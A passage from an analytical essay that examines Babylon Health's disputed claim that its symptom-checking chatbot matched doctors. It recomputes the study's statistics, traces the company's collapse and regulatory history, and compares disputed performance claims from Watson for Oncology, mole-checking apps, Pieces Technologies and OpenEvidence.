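Coiera objected that the study had only one outside judge, Benjamin White, and that good practice requires several independent assessors and a measure of how closely they agree. Babylon did not calculate such a measure, although its own two GPs accepted far fewer of the software's lists than White did.

Razzaki and colleagues called the software's lists comparable in quality to the doctors' on the ratings from White and one of the GPs, because its scores fell within the range of the doctors' scores. Both raters scored Doctor B lowest among the doctors, and without Doctor B the software would have come last with both. The third rater, who was the harshest, scored the software below every doctor, including Doctor B.

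The second GP rated the software's lists excellent slightly more often than the doctors' lists (36% against an average of 32%), but also rated them poor much more often (47% against 29%). A health service would want to know which patients got the poor lists, and a single pass rate doesn't show that.

Coiera warned that assessors with ties to the company bring a risk of bias. Any such bias does not seem to have helped Babylon, because its own GPs were much harder on the software than the outside judge was. The GPs also did not know which lists came from the software. The size of the disagreement is a problem, though, because when one doctor accepts 83 lists out of 100 and another accepts 52 of the same lists, the score depends on the doctor at least as much as on the lists. Razzaki and colleagues admitted that there is probably no adequate "gold standard" for a list of possible diagnoses,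 and called for a study of agreement among a larger sample of doctors. Johri's November statement did not mention the judging.

The triage results were Babylon's best evidence, although Coiera's complaint about the judges applies to them too. White considered 97% of the software's triage advice safe, while one of Babylon's GPs considered 81% of it safe, and Babylon's publicity gave only the 97% figure. But that GP also considered the doctors' advice less safe than White did. Even without Doctor B, the doctors' average was lower than the software's score under three of the four assessors.

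### What a statistical test would have found

Coiera considered the lack of statistical testing a critical flaw. Babylon had reported that one number was higher than another without testing whether chance could explain the difference. Johri replied that the purpose was "an initial comparison through statistical summaries rather than detailed statistical analysis". He added that the study had used twice as many vignettes as the 2015 audit.

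The comparison with the audit doesn't help him much. The audit covered 23 symptom checkers that varied widely in accuracy, and a modest number of cases is enough to tell a very good tool from a very bad one. But Babylon was claiming that its software performed about as well as doctors. To support that, a study has to rule out any difference large enough to matter, which takes far more data.

The published percentages and caseloads are enough to work out the underlying counts and run a rough version of the missing test. The doctors found the right condition in 328 of their 396 consultations, or 82.8%. This is lower than the paper's 83.9% because pooling the consultations gives more weight to Doctor B, who saw the most patients. The software found the right condition in 80 of 100 consultations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the software being about 11.5 points worse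 to about 6 points better. Without Doctor B, the doctors found the right condition in 278 of 318 consultations, and the interval runs from about 16 points worse to about 1 point better. These figures treat every consultation as independent, but several doctors saw each vignette, so the true intervals may be somewhat different.

The data therefore don't show that the software was worse than the doctors, and they don't come close to showing that it was as good. A ten-point difference in recall would mean one more missed condition for every ten patients. A study would need roughly 900 consultations on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 85% and 80%, although giving everyone the same cases would reduce that number.

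Babylon's triage advantage is not statistically significant either. White judged the doctors' advice safe in 367 of 396 consultations (92.7%) and the software's in 97 of 100. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in eight, and researchers usually require less than one in 20. The gaps of 32 and 18 points in the two Babylon GPs' ratings of the lists are very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the comparisons whose counts can be recovered, the only clear differences favored the doctors.

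Baker and colleagues added confidence intervals for the doctors' averages, but these address only part of this criticism. The software's recall lies inside the doctors' interval, but so would a recall of 76%, and failing to find a difference in a small study is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### The exam score

The same lack of data undermines the exam score. The 72% pass mark lies inside the confidence interval for the pooled result and for each part. The intervals are about 62% to 96% for the written-paper cases (13 out of 15) and about 59% to 86% for the consultation cases (27 out of 36). A program whose true success rate was exactly 72% would get at least 13 out of 15 about one time in six, and at least 27 out of 36 about four times in ten.

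Coiera's main objection to the exam comparison was the three-guess rule. He assumed that human candidates had to give a single diagnosis, and asked for the software's first-guess score, which Babylon did not publish. According to Wakeford's *MRCGP annual report aug 2017 jul 2018*, candidates got one mark for each correct answer on the written paper and nothing for a wrong one.

Coiera did not raise another problem, which comes from the way the examiners set the pass mark. For the written paper, Wakeford explains, a panel estimates how a candidate who is just good enough would do on each question. The examiners turn these estimates into a passing score and adjust it for measurement error. For the consultations, they use the scores of candidates whose performance seemed borderline. Each pass mark therefore applies to a particular set of questions, and no panel set one for the 51 cases that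 Babylon took from a self-test and revision books. If those cases were easier than the real exam, a candidate who was just good enough might have scored 85% on them, and Babylon's 81% would have been a fail. They might also have been harder, in which case 81% understates Babylon's performance. Since nobody knows how the difficulty compared, we can learn very little from comparing 81% with the 72% pass mark.

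Babylon never gave a good answer to this objection. Its medical director had defended the source of the questions and the pass mark, but not the three-guess rule. Johri's November statement did not discuss the exam.

### Weighting by how common the illness is

Johri's best argument was that the 100 vignettes made the software look worse than it would in practice. He wrote that Babylon had deliberately mixed common and rare diseases, while a real-world setting would "strongly favour common conditions". Razzaki and colleagues had weighted the cases by frequency to correct for this. The weighting raised the software's recall to 97.9%, its precision from 44.4% to 83.3%, and its F1 from 57.1% to 90.0%. Only Doctor C had higher weighted recall, at 99.96%.

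The idea is sound, because GPs see far more colds than rare diseases. Software that reliably recognises common illnesses would serve most patients well, even if missing a rare one can be more dangerous.

The problem is that very few cases decide the result. Doctor A, whose recall fell to 52.0%, missed nine of 47 cases, so those nine carried 48% of the total weight, and one vignette was mainly responsible. Suppose that vignette alone carried 40% of the weight. By the standard statistical formula for unequal weights, Doctor A's weighted score would then contain no more information than a test with about six equally weighted cases (1 ÷ 0.4²).

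The software's 97.9% is fragile for the same reason. Missing one of the few most common conditions in the set could have lowered its score as sharply as Doctor A's. The software recognised each of those conditions as one author had described it, but real patients describe the same illness in many different ways, and this test could not show whether the software would recognise them all.

Babylon kept using the figure after the criticism began. In July 2018 the GP magazine *Pulse* ran *Babylon's 'chatbot' claims were no more than clever PR*, a column by Sam Finnikin, a GP and research fellow at the University of Birmingham. Babylon's response, printed below the column, repeated the press release's figures for common conditions. It mentioned that the study had limitations but did not say that these figures depended on so few cases.

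### The Lancet letter

Management in Practice reported that Fraser and colleagues commended Babylon for "a fairly detailed description" of how it had developed and tested the system. They also thought the system might be an improvement on the average symptom checker. But they concluded, as quoted by Digital Health, that the study did not offer "convincing evidence" that Babylon's system "can perform better than doctors in any realistic situation". They added that there was "a possibility that it might perform significantly worse", and that confidence in patient safety required further clinical evaluation.

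Johri replied that Babylon had never intended to show or claim that its AI could outperform doctors "in natural settings". This is mostly a fair description of the paper. Razzaki and colleagues claimed that the software's triage advice was safer than the doctors' on average, but otherwise they claimed only comparable performance under test conditions. Johri's reply poorly describes Babylon's press release, in which the company did not limit its comparison with top-rated clinicians to role-play with invented patients.

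The second half of the letter's conclusion is more damaging, because a system that might be much worse than doctors can't be described as equivalent to them. The intervals calculated above support this objection, since the study's results are compatible with software that misses the right condition in 10% more cases than doctors do. The study also couldn't measure what would happen when patients did the typing. Johri responded that generalising from the "pilot" would require further studies, which is close to agreeing with Fraser and colleagues.

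By that November, Babylon's public claim was also far narrower than the one it had made in June. In a statement to *The Times*, quoted by Postelnicu, a spokesperson said that the chatbot had performed on par with doctors "on specific primary care cases under test conditions". This claim was at least about the experiment Babylon had run, but the evidence still did not establish it, for the statistical reasons above.

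### The studies that Babylon promised

Finnikin's column mainly objected that Babylon had laid out its paper to look like a journal article, although no journal had reviewed it and it had no conflict-of-interest statement. The company replied that researchers routinely share early findings, that academics from Stanford and Yale New Haven Health were among the authors, and that it would publish a more extensive, peer-reviewed study "later in the year". It is normal to share a paper before peer review, but much less normal to launch it with a press campaign about an exam result. Finnikin was right that many readers would not have known the difference between this paper and a peer-reviewed article.

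The journal version did not appear until November 2020, and it reported the same experiment. Its conflict-of-interest statement lists eight of the nine authors as current or former Babylon employees.

A larger study, *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020), had appeared that August. It tested two ways of ranking diseases on 1,671 vignettes and compared them with 44 doctors. The standard method ranks diseases by how probable they are, given everything known about the patient. The new method ranks them by how many of the patient's symptoms each disease accounts for. One version estimates how many symptoms would disappear if a doctor could cure that disease and change nothing else. The paper's example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so the standard method may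 rank it highly, although it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms. The new method would favour angina, which could cause them.

The doctors averaged 71.40%, the standard method 72.52% and the new method 77.26%, which put the new method in the top quarter of the doctors. With 1,671 cases, the confidence intervals for the software's scores extend only about two points either side. The larger sample is a good answer to the complaint about small numbers, and the study supports Babylon's claim of parity on written cases much better than the 2018 study did. However, it came from the company's own researchers and did not test whether patients could get the same results from the software.

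In November 2018, Johri told Digital Health that Babylon and its academic partners were already carrying out a "larger, real-world study", which they intended to submit for peer review. Neither 2020 paper was that study, since both used written cases. Baker and colleagues still listed tests on real-world patients, for example in a clinic, as future work.

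## Why did Babylon fail, and did the disputed claim play a part?

Babylon's biggest fundraising came nine months after Fraser and colleagues' letter in *The Lancet*. In August 2019, investors including Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund put in $550 million, more than any European digital health firm had ever raised, according to Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023). Kampmann's *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence* (2024), an academic case study based on interviews, public events and company filings, gives the total as $380 million. Even at the lower figure, investors valued Babylon at about $2 billion when its revenue was $16 million. Four years later, an American firm bought one of its British subsidiaries for £500,000.

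### From the exam claim to insolvency

Babylon gained a powerful supporter when Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, soon after the exam announcement. Kampmann recounts that Hancock praised the chatbot in newspaper articles, in Parliament and at an event at Babylon's headquarters. The same year, the company signed a $100 million deal with the insurer Prudential to offer its app in several Asian countries.

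The government had relaxed the rule that patients register with a GP practice near their home, so people from all over London could join GP at Hand. In *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, another academic case study, Powell (2026) reports that the service had over 51,000 patients by 2019. Kampmann reports over 96,000 by the end of 2020. Babylon also signed a ten-year deal with an NHS hospital trust in Wolverhampton and promoted it as a service for 300,000 people, but Powell reports that 5,000 signed up.

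From 2020 Babylon concentrated on the United States, and in October 2021 it joined the New York Stock Exchange by merging with Alkuri Global. Alkuri was a special purpose acquisition company, a shell that raises money on the stock market to merge with a private firm. The deal valued Babylon at $4.2 billion. Babylon disclosed in the merger prospectus that Alkuri's directors had not obtained a fairness opinion, an outside adviser's view of whether the terms are reasonable. Many of Alkuri's investors withdrew their money before the merger, and Kampmann calculates that Babylon received $229 million of the $575 million it had hoped for. A year later, its shares cost 37 cents.

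The company laid off hundreds of people and gave up its NHS hospital contracts. By May 2023 its main lender, AlbaCore, was preparing to take it off the stock market. Babylon lost $63.2 million in the first quarter of 2023, which Sifted describes as double the loss of a year earlier. But the 2022 figure included a one-off gain of $78.8 million from the listing, according to MobiHealthNews' *Digital health firm Babylon plans to go private*. Without that gain, the loss would have fallen from about $108 million to $63 million, so the cuts were reducing losses, but too slowly.

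A rescue merger fell through in August 2023, and Babylon closed its US headquarters. In September it agreed to sell most of its assets to eMed Healthcare of Miami, which took over GP at Hand. Sifted reported that by October the parts Babylon had sold had raised less than $7 million.

### Why the money ran out

The NHS pays a GP practice a fixed sum per patient per year, however often the patient needs a doctor. Kampmann puts the average for England at about £155 in 2019–20, while a former employee told Sifted that Babylon received £100. Practices get less for young, healthy patients, which may explain the difference.

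In 2022 Parsa said that the payment assumed patients of the age Babylon attracted would use the service two or three times a year, but they were using it six or seven times, and the company was losing money on every one of them. A payment of £155 a year works out at £52 to £78 per appointment for two or three appointments, and £22 to £26 for six or seven. The amount per appointment has to cover the doctor, the clinics and the software.

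Babylon had counted on the chatbot to reduce appointments. Powell cites a 2019 evaluation of GP at Hand, which found that its patients were younger and healthier than those of other practices but used the service more than expected. About 55% had used the symptom checker, but they did not think it replaced a consultation. Better diagnosis would not necessarily have changed this, because a patient whose app correctly identifies a chest infection still needs a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. Kampmann also points to long waits elsewhere in the NHS. People who had struggled to get any appointment used Babylon's quick video appointments.

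Meanwhile, the company grew from 705 staff at the end of 2018 to about 1,700 at its peak in mid-2022, by Sifted's figures. Parsa gave senior managers copies of *Blitzscaling*, a book by the technology investor Reid Hoffman about growing very fast. Former employees told Sifted that the company was spread too thin and kept underestimating how much health care differs between places. In Britain, a headache and fever might mean a cold, but in South-East Asia they could mean dengue, so Babylon had to pay local doctors to add to the chatbot's medical data. In Missouri, it signed up people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and found that many didn't have a smartphone that could run the app. A former employee estimated that the fix, which included a web version and door-to-door recruitment, cost an extra $3–5 million.

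The American business was also far bigger than the British one and worked differently. Under what Babylon called value-based care, an insurer paid it a monthly amount for each member, and Babylon became responsible for the members' medical costs, including treatment by hospitals it did not run. Babylon kept some or all of the difference if costs were below the agreed amount, and paid some or all of the excess if they were above it. The figures below are from Babylon's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2023), part of its last annual report. The percentages are calculated from them.

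| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $79.3m | $320.8m | $1,109.7m |
| Revenue from value-based care | $26.0m | $218.8m | $1,026.3m |
| Revenue from software licences | $24.6m | $60.1m | $28.9m |
| Claims (members' outside medical bills) | $25.1m | $219.6m | $1,017.0m |
| Claims as a share of value-based care revenue | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Operating loss | $201.0m | $312.7m | $369.8m |
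| US members in value-based care | 66,000 | 167,000 | 261,000 |

Babylon spent almost everything the insurers paid it on medical bills, which left little to pay its own clinicians, engineers and managers. It added 94,000 members in 2022, and its operating loss grew by $57 million. Investors had covered its losses for years, but Kampmann notes that venture capital dried up in 2022 as interest rates rose.

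The symptom checker had little to do with this revenue. Payments to Babylon under the American contracts did not depend on whether members used its digital platform. Software licences brought in under 3% of its revenue in 2022, down from 31% in 2020.

### David Watkins's recordings

David Watkins, a cancer specialist in the NHS, first tried the chatbot in 2017. Over the next three years he typed in the symptoms of invented patients and posted dozens of screen recordings on Twitter under a pseudonym. In several of them, according to MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’*, he described symptoms of a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung, and the chatbot told him he could deal with it at home.

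Powell describes another of his tests, in which a man and a woman reported identical chest pain. The chatbot advised the man to go to an emergency department, but gave the woman information about panic attacks and suggested that she see a GP. A triage calculation like the one in Babylon's 2018 paper could produce this result. Heart attacks are less common in women than in men of the same age, so the calculation would give a woman with the same pain a lower probability of having one, and a small drop can change the recommendation. Powell also mentions a 66-year-old woman with breast pain. The software asked whether she was pregnant and did not list breast cancer as a possibility.

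Watkins gave up his anonymity in February 2020, when he debated Babylon at the Royal Society of Medicine in London. He said in Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) that he had first told the company about the flaws three years earlier. Babylon responded with a press release that called him a "Twitter troll". MedCity News reported at the time that the company had asked a panel of clinicians to examine about 100 tests he had raised concerns about, and had corrected 20 errors, though it did not confirm which. Babylon also invited him to join an open, independent analysis of the software.

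Watkins was looking for faults, so 20 errors in 100 tests is not an estimate of how often ordinary users got bad advice. It is still a poor result for Babylon, because one doctor outside the company found those errors in a product the public was already using. The recordings are evidence about the app patients were using, but they do not disprove the 2018 study, because Babylon had tested an unreleased model.

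Babylon also argued that the NHS had validated its technology as safe and that no patient had reported being harmed. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, a university teaching case, describes an internal validation that found appropriate triage in every case, but the validation claim is hard to check because the details do not appear to be public. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, since a patient whose heart attack the app missed might die or never report it.

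### What the medicines regulator did

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain, including some software. Watkins says he raised his concerns with the authorities in 2017. Lintern (2021) reports in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* that the MHRA started to look at concerns about the chatbot in 2018. According to Medical Brief, Babylon said that year that the agency had confirmed the company was not under formal investigation, while the MHRA would not comment on individual companies. Watkins told Pulse that he got a response in August 2019 but felt the agency was not taking the measures needed to protect patients.

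He met the regulator in October 2020 and then received a letter from Duncan McPherson, its clinical director for devices. "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share," McPherson wrote, as quoted in Lintern's article in *The Independent*. McPherson added that some of the issues fell outside the agency's remit and that confidentiality prevented him from saying more about any specific investigation. The public learned of the letter in March 2021 through Lintern's article and HSJ's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*.

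Babylon replied that it did not believe the MHRA had made any public statement about the product's safety, and that the agency had imposed no penalties. This was accurate, but only because the MHRA had put its concerns in a private letter. That month, somebody made a freedom of information request for the agency's correspondence with doctors about Babylon. The agency refused because the Enterprise Act 2002 bars public authorities from releasing such information about a business that "continues to exist" (MHRA, *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)*, 2021). A request made now might get a different answer because Babylon has failed, although eMed took over its British operation.

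McPherson's letter is the strongest official evidence against the chatbot, but it is fairly limited. In the passages that became public, he did not say how often the software went wrong, how many of Watkins's examples the MHRA had checked, or whether any patient had been harmed.

### How the chatbot could be sold as a low-risk device

Babylon stated on its website that it had registered the triage part of its service with the MHRA as a class 1 device, the lowest risk class, which also covers spectacles and sticking plasters. The manufacturer decides that its product belongs in this class, declares that it meets the rules and registers it. The MHRA did not have to approve a class 1 chatbot before the public used it (MedCity News, 2021).

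Under the MHRA's guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, a symptom checker belongs in class I unless it can "allow direct diagnosis". In that case it belongs in class IIa, where an outside body has to check the manufacturer's work. Software counts as allowing direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself, if it gives decisive information for making one, or if "claims are made" that it can perform diagnostic tasks as a clinician does.

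By that test, Babylon's announcement that its AI was "on-par with practicing clinicians" looks like a class IIa claim for a class I product. Powell dates the guidance to 2020, so it does not prove that the company broke the rules in 2018. But it helps explain why Babylon, which had a commercial reason to compare its software with doctors, cited "regulatory reasons" in the press release for not calling its advice a diagnosis.

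A stricter European regulation would have ended this arrangement, but Britain left the EU before it took effect. To its credit, Babylon had the product certified under the European rules anyway. Its manual, *Symptom Checker (‘Triage’)* (2022), describes the product as a class IIb device, two steps above its original class.

Babylon also claims far less in the manual than it did in its 2018 publicity. It tells users that the software does not give a medical diagnosis, should not replace talking to a professional, and lists possible conditions in no particular order. The 2018 exam score, however, had depended on how the software ranked them. Babylon also warns people not to use the checker for symptoms of a heart attack, such as severe chest pain. That rules out some of the situations Watkins had tested, but many people with chest pain would use a symptom checker to find out whether they were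 having a heart attack.

### What the insiders said

The best-known inside account comes from Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who worked at Babylon from late 2016 to late 2017. He told MedCity News that when he arrived, the AI the company was promoting was "actually just decision trees within spreadsheets". That describes the software about a year and a half before the exam claim. Harvey also said that his colleagues were "very quickly starting to build" a probabilistic model. The 2018 paper describes such a model, a Bayesian network, and its account of how doctors supplied the probabilities agrees with Harvey's. He had left by the time Babylon ran the study.

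A former employee made a similar charge in an anonymous email to Watkins, which MedCity News reviewed. The employee wrote that the chatbot was "not AI at all" and that the doctors' estimates varied too much for any reliable model to use. The first claim depends on how AI is defined, and researchers have long counted Bayesian networks as AI. The second would be serious if true, but outsiders cannot check it because Babylon never published the individual estimates.

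Several people described staged demonstrations. Harvey said that data scientists slept in the office for several nights to build an impressive display for a BBC film crew, and that it was nothing like the real product. A designer gave *Wired* a similar account, which Powell cites. Two former senior employees told Sifted that the video portal Parsa demonstrated at the June 2018 launch was a mock-up by a marketing firm, though one added that Babylon had built parts of it. These accounts support each other, which makes them more credible than the anonymous email, but none shows that Babylon falsified its study results.

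It is less clear why Babylon later removed its launch video from the internet, and no published document confirms the reason. Watkins believes the MHRA ordered the removal. Harvey suspects pressure from the Royal College of Physicians and other medical bodies. A former employee told Sifted that the removal followed criticism of the word "diagnostics", while the company said at the time that it often removed old content.

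Watkins has gone further and accused Babylon of lying about safety. He compared Parsa with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom an American court convicted of fraud. Neither Kampmann nor Sifted reports any prosecution of Parsa. Parsa and Babylon did not reply to MedCity News or Sifted in 2023. Babylon did publish each doctor's scores in its study, which let Coiera show that the claim was weak. But it also made employees sign non-disclosure agreements, which Kampmann says it used to silence people even after they had left. This may be why so much of the inside evidence is anonymous.

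### Did the claim help to raise money?

Kampmann argues that the idea of an automated doctor was crucial to Babylon's fundraising, because it was unclear how else the company would make a profit. He quotes a 2020 prediction by one of its investors, Vostok New Ventures, that the firm with the most data would "produce the best diagnoses", win more customers and so collect more data. But he reports, partly from an interview at Babylon's office, that the company could not improve its software's output simply by feeding in more patient data.

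But investors believed in the technology before the exam score. Babylon had raised about $85 million by 2017, some of it from the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Hussein Kanji of Hoxton Ventures, another early backer, told Sifted that the "big vision", the entrepreneur and the market attracted him. No investor in these accounts says that the 81% persuaded them. The score most likely helped by adding a widely reported number to a story that many of them already believed.

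Babylon raised money despite the criticism. Investors agreed to the 2019 round after Coiera's review and the *Lancet* letter, and the stock-market listing went ahead seven months after newspapers reported the MHRA's concerns. The claim may even have made the collapse larger, because the investors' money paid for hiring and expansion that Babylon could not sustain.

The bankruptcy is weak evidence that the software was inaccurate, because accurate software probably wouldn't have saved the company. In 2022, Babylon's American contracts paid it just over $1 billion, and it owed just over $1 billion in medical bills under them. Even if its symptom checker had been as good as the best doctor in the 2018 study, Babylon would still have had to pay for its members' operations, hospital stays and medicines. With better contracts, it might have stayed in business even with a mediocre symptom checker.

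## Which other medical AI firms made performance claims that were later disputed?

While Babylon was preparing its exam claim, IBM was selling hospitals Watson for Oncology, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment but was not a chatbot. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted the possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it.

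### Watson for Oncology

IBM's main evidence was how often the program agreed with a tumour board, the panel of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists that decides a patient's treatment. The best-known figure is 93%. It comes from *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018), which compared the program's advice with a board's decisions on 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. Several authors worked for IBM.

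The program and the board initially agreed in 73% of cases. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, and some treatments and guidelines had changed since. So in 2016 it reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, without seeing the program's advice, and agreement rose to 93%. Updating old decisions was reasonable, but the board did not reconsider the cases where it had already agreed with the program, so the score could only go up. Somashekhar and colleagues also counted a match when the program listed the board's choice only as "for consideration".

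Even a fair agreement rate would not show that the advice was correct. Suppose the board chose the best treatment for 80% of its patients. A program that agreed with the board 93% of the time could have been right for anywhere from 73% to 87% of them. A program that always chose the best treatment would have agreed with the board only 80% of the time, which is a lower score than Watson's.

Watson's training also reflected the preferences of one American hospital, so its agreement rate partly measured how closely other hospitals' practices resembled Sloan Kettering's. In September 2017 the health news site STAT reported that a Danish hospital had dropped the program after its doctors agreed with it in only about a third of cases. The Danish doctors may have been following different guidelines. Neither the 93% nor the 33% agreement rate measures whether patients would have lived longer with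 Watson's recommendations or their doctors'.

In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of STAT reported that, according to internal IBM slides, the company's cancer treatment program had given "unsafe and incorrect" advice. Its trainers had mostly used invented patients instead of real ones, from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and a few specialists had decided the right treatment for each cancer. The program was therefore learning those specialists' opinions, without data on how their patients had fared. For one man with lung cancer who was already bleeding, it suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it believed that this case was part of a test and not a real patient.

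IBM replied that it had improved the program in response to customer feedback and new research. It later dropped the program, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to an investment firm.

### The mole-checking apps

In February 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, challenged the marketing of two simpler products, the phone apps MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole, and the apps rated their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as low, medium or high. The marketers claimed that the apps could detect melanoma, even at an early stage.

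The FTC alleged that they lacked adequate evidence for this. Two years earlier, *Diagnostic inaccuracy of smartphone applications for melanoma detection* (Wolf et al., 2013) had tested four unnamed apps on photographs of 60 melanomas and 128 harmless growths. Three of the four wrongly classed at least 30% of the melanomas as no cause for concern. The app that missed the fewest sent the photographs to a dermatologist.

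MelApp's seller settled with the FTC for $17,963, and the original marketer of Mole Detective settled for $3,930. Two other marketers of Mole Detective did not settle, and the FTC took them to court. The settlements barred the companies from claiming that an app could detect melanoma unless they had reliable scientific evidence from tests on people.

Under the FTC's substantiation policy, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence this takes depends on the kind of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. For health claims, the FTC usually asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a clinical trial, the advertiser must have that level of proof. In the melanoma app case,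 the FTC therefore had to show only that the marketers lacked good evidence that their apps detected melanomas, not that the apps missed them.

One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented. She worried that strict demands for proof would discourage useful health apps, and that the majority was treating the advertisements as a promise to replace medical care. Her worry is reasonable for an app that tells people to see a doctor anyway, but less persuasive for one that may rate a melanoma as low risk, because a user who trusts that rating has no reason to make an appointment.

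### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals generative AI software that summarised patients' records for the staff treating them. It advertised its own figure of less than one in 100,000 for the software's "severe hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the company's claimed error rates were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

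In September 2024 the two sides settled under the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing. It said it had reported its error rate accurately and that Paxton's announcement misrepresented the settlement. For five years, Pieces must define any measure it advertises and explain how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to check the measure.

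Paxton did not publish an error rate of his own, so outsiders still don't know how often the software was wrong. To be 95% confident in the claim that errors happen less than once in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to examine about 300,000 summaries and find no errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A company can also report almost any rate it likes if it defines "severe" errors narrowly enough, so the requirement to publish definitions was probably the most useful part of the settlement.

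### OpenEvidence's perfect score

OpenEvidence, founded in 2022, makes a chatbot that answers doctors' questions and cites the medical literature. In a press release of 15 August 2025, the company announced that its software was the first AI to get a perfect score on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-part exam that American doctors must pass (OpenEvidence, 2025). About two years earlier, it had called its software the first AI to score over 90% and compared the result with "expert-level performance".

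OpenEvidence reported both scores itself. By August 2025, such scores did little to distinguish medical AI products. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, a rival called Pathway had already claimed 96%, and OpenEvidence's own evaluation gave ChatGPT-5 97%. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed in the same article that an exam score is not the best way to judge the product in clinical use. He said the result was relevant to students preparing for the exam, a much more modest claim than the press release's headline suggested.

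On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work, with three general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

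One test used 500 questions in the style of the licensing exam. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that OpenEvidence scored 89.6%, with 52 wrong answers, and Gemini scored 97.4%. The confidence interval for OpenEvidence's score is about 87% to 92%. A second test used 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI developed. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% on it, and OpenEvidence scored 62.6%.

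The published *Peer Review File* shows that these were originally the only two tests. An anonymous reviewer objected that the general-purpose models might have seen the questions in training. The reviewer also pointed out that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model marked the answers, and that another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single marker with a panel of three models, but these were the same general-purpose models they were testing.

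They also added a third, much better test, in which 12 physicians rated answers to 100 questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written it. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Google's AI-written search summaries, included as an extra comparison, averaged 3.27. All 12 physicians rated the general models above the clinical tools overall, although they agreed only weakly about individual answers. OpenEvidence trailed the general models most on clarity, where it averaged 2.84. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful or made-up content.

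OpenEvidence wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and an apology. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the company accused the NYU group of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the group had asked for access to its software to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that the authors stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as required. The company that owns UpToDate complained that the study had a small sample and no rigorous standard for what counted as a right answer.

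OpenEvidence also argued that its rivals had memorised the exam questions, and the argument has some merit. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, asks whether the company would have dismissed the licensing exam as unrepresentative if its own tool had done badly on it. Memorisation could explain why the general models scored so well, but not why OpenEvidence's system, which had a perfect score on the licensing exam, missed 52 questions of the same type. The company may have achieved its 100% score on other questions, or with a different model from the one doctors were using, in which case the score was weak evidence of how well the product worked.

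### The study that came out the other way

Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison. They released it less than two weeks later. The new paper, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June. The researchers showed physicians in the relevant specialty two unlabelled answers to a question and asked which was better. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

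Feng and colleagues report win differences, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking, with its largest lead (38.8 points) on sources. These numbers measure which answers physicians preferred. OpenEvidence won 38.1% of its accuracy comparisons with Claude, so in most of them the physician either preferred Claude's answer or saw no difference.

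None of the authors has ties to OpenEvidence. They come from several American universities, and the statisticians fixed their analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of those who did already had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured its answers more strongly than the others did, though both groups put it first.

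| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
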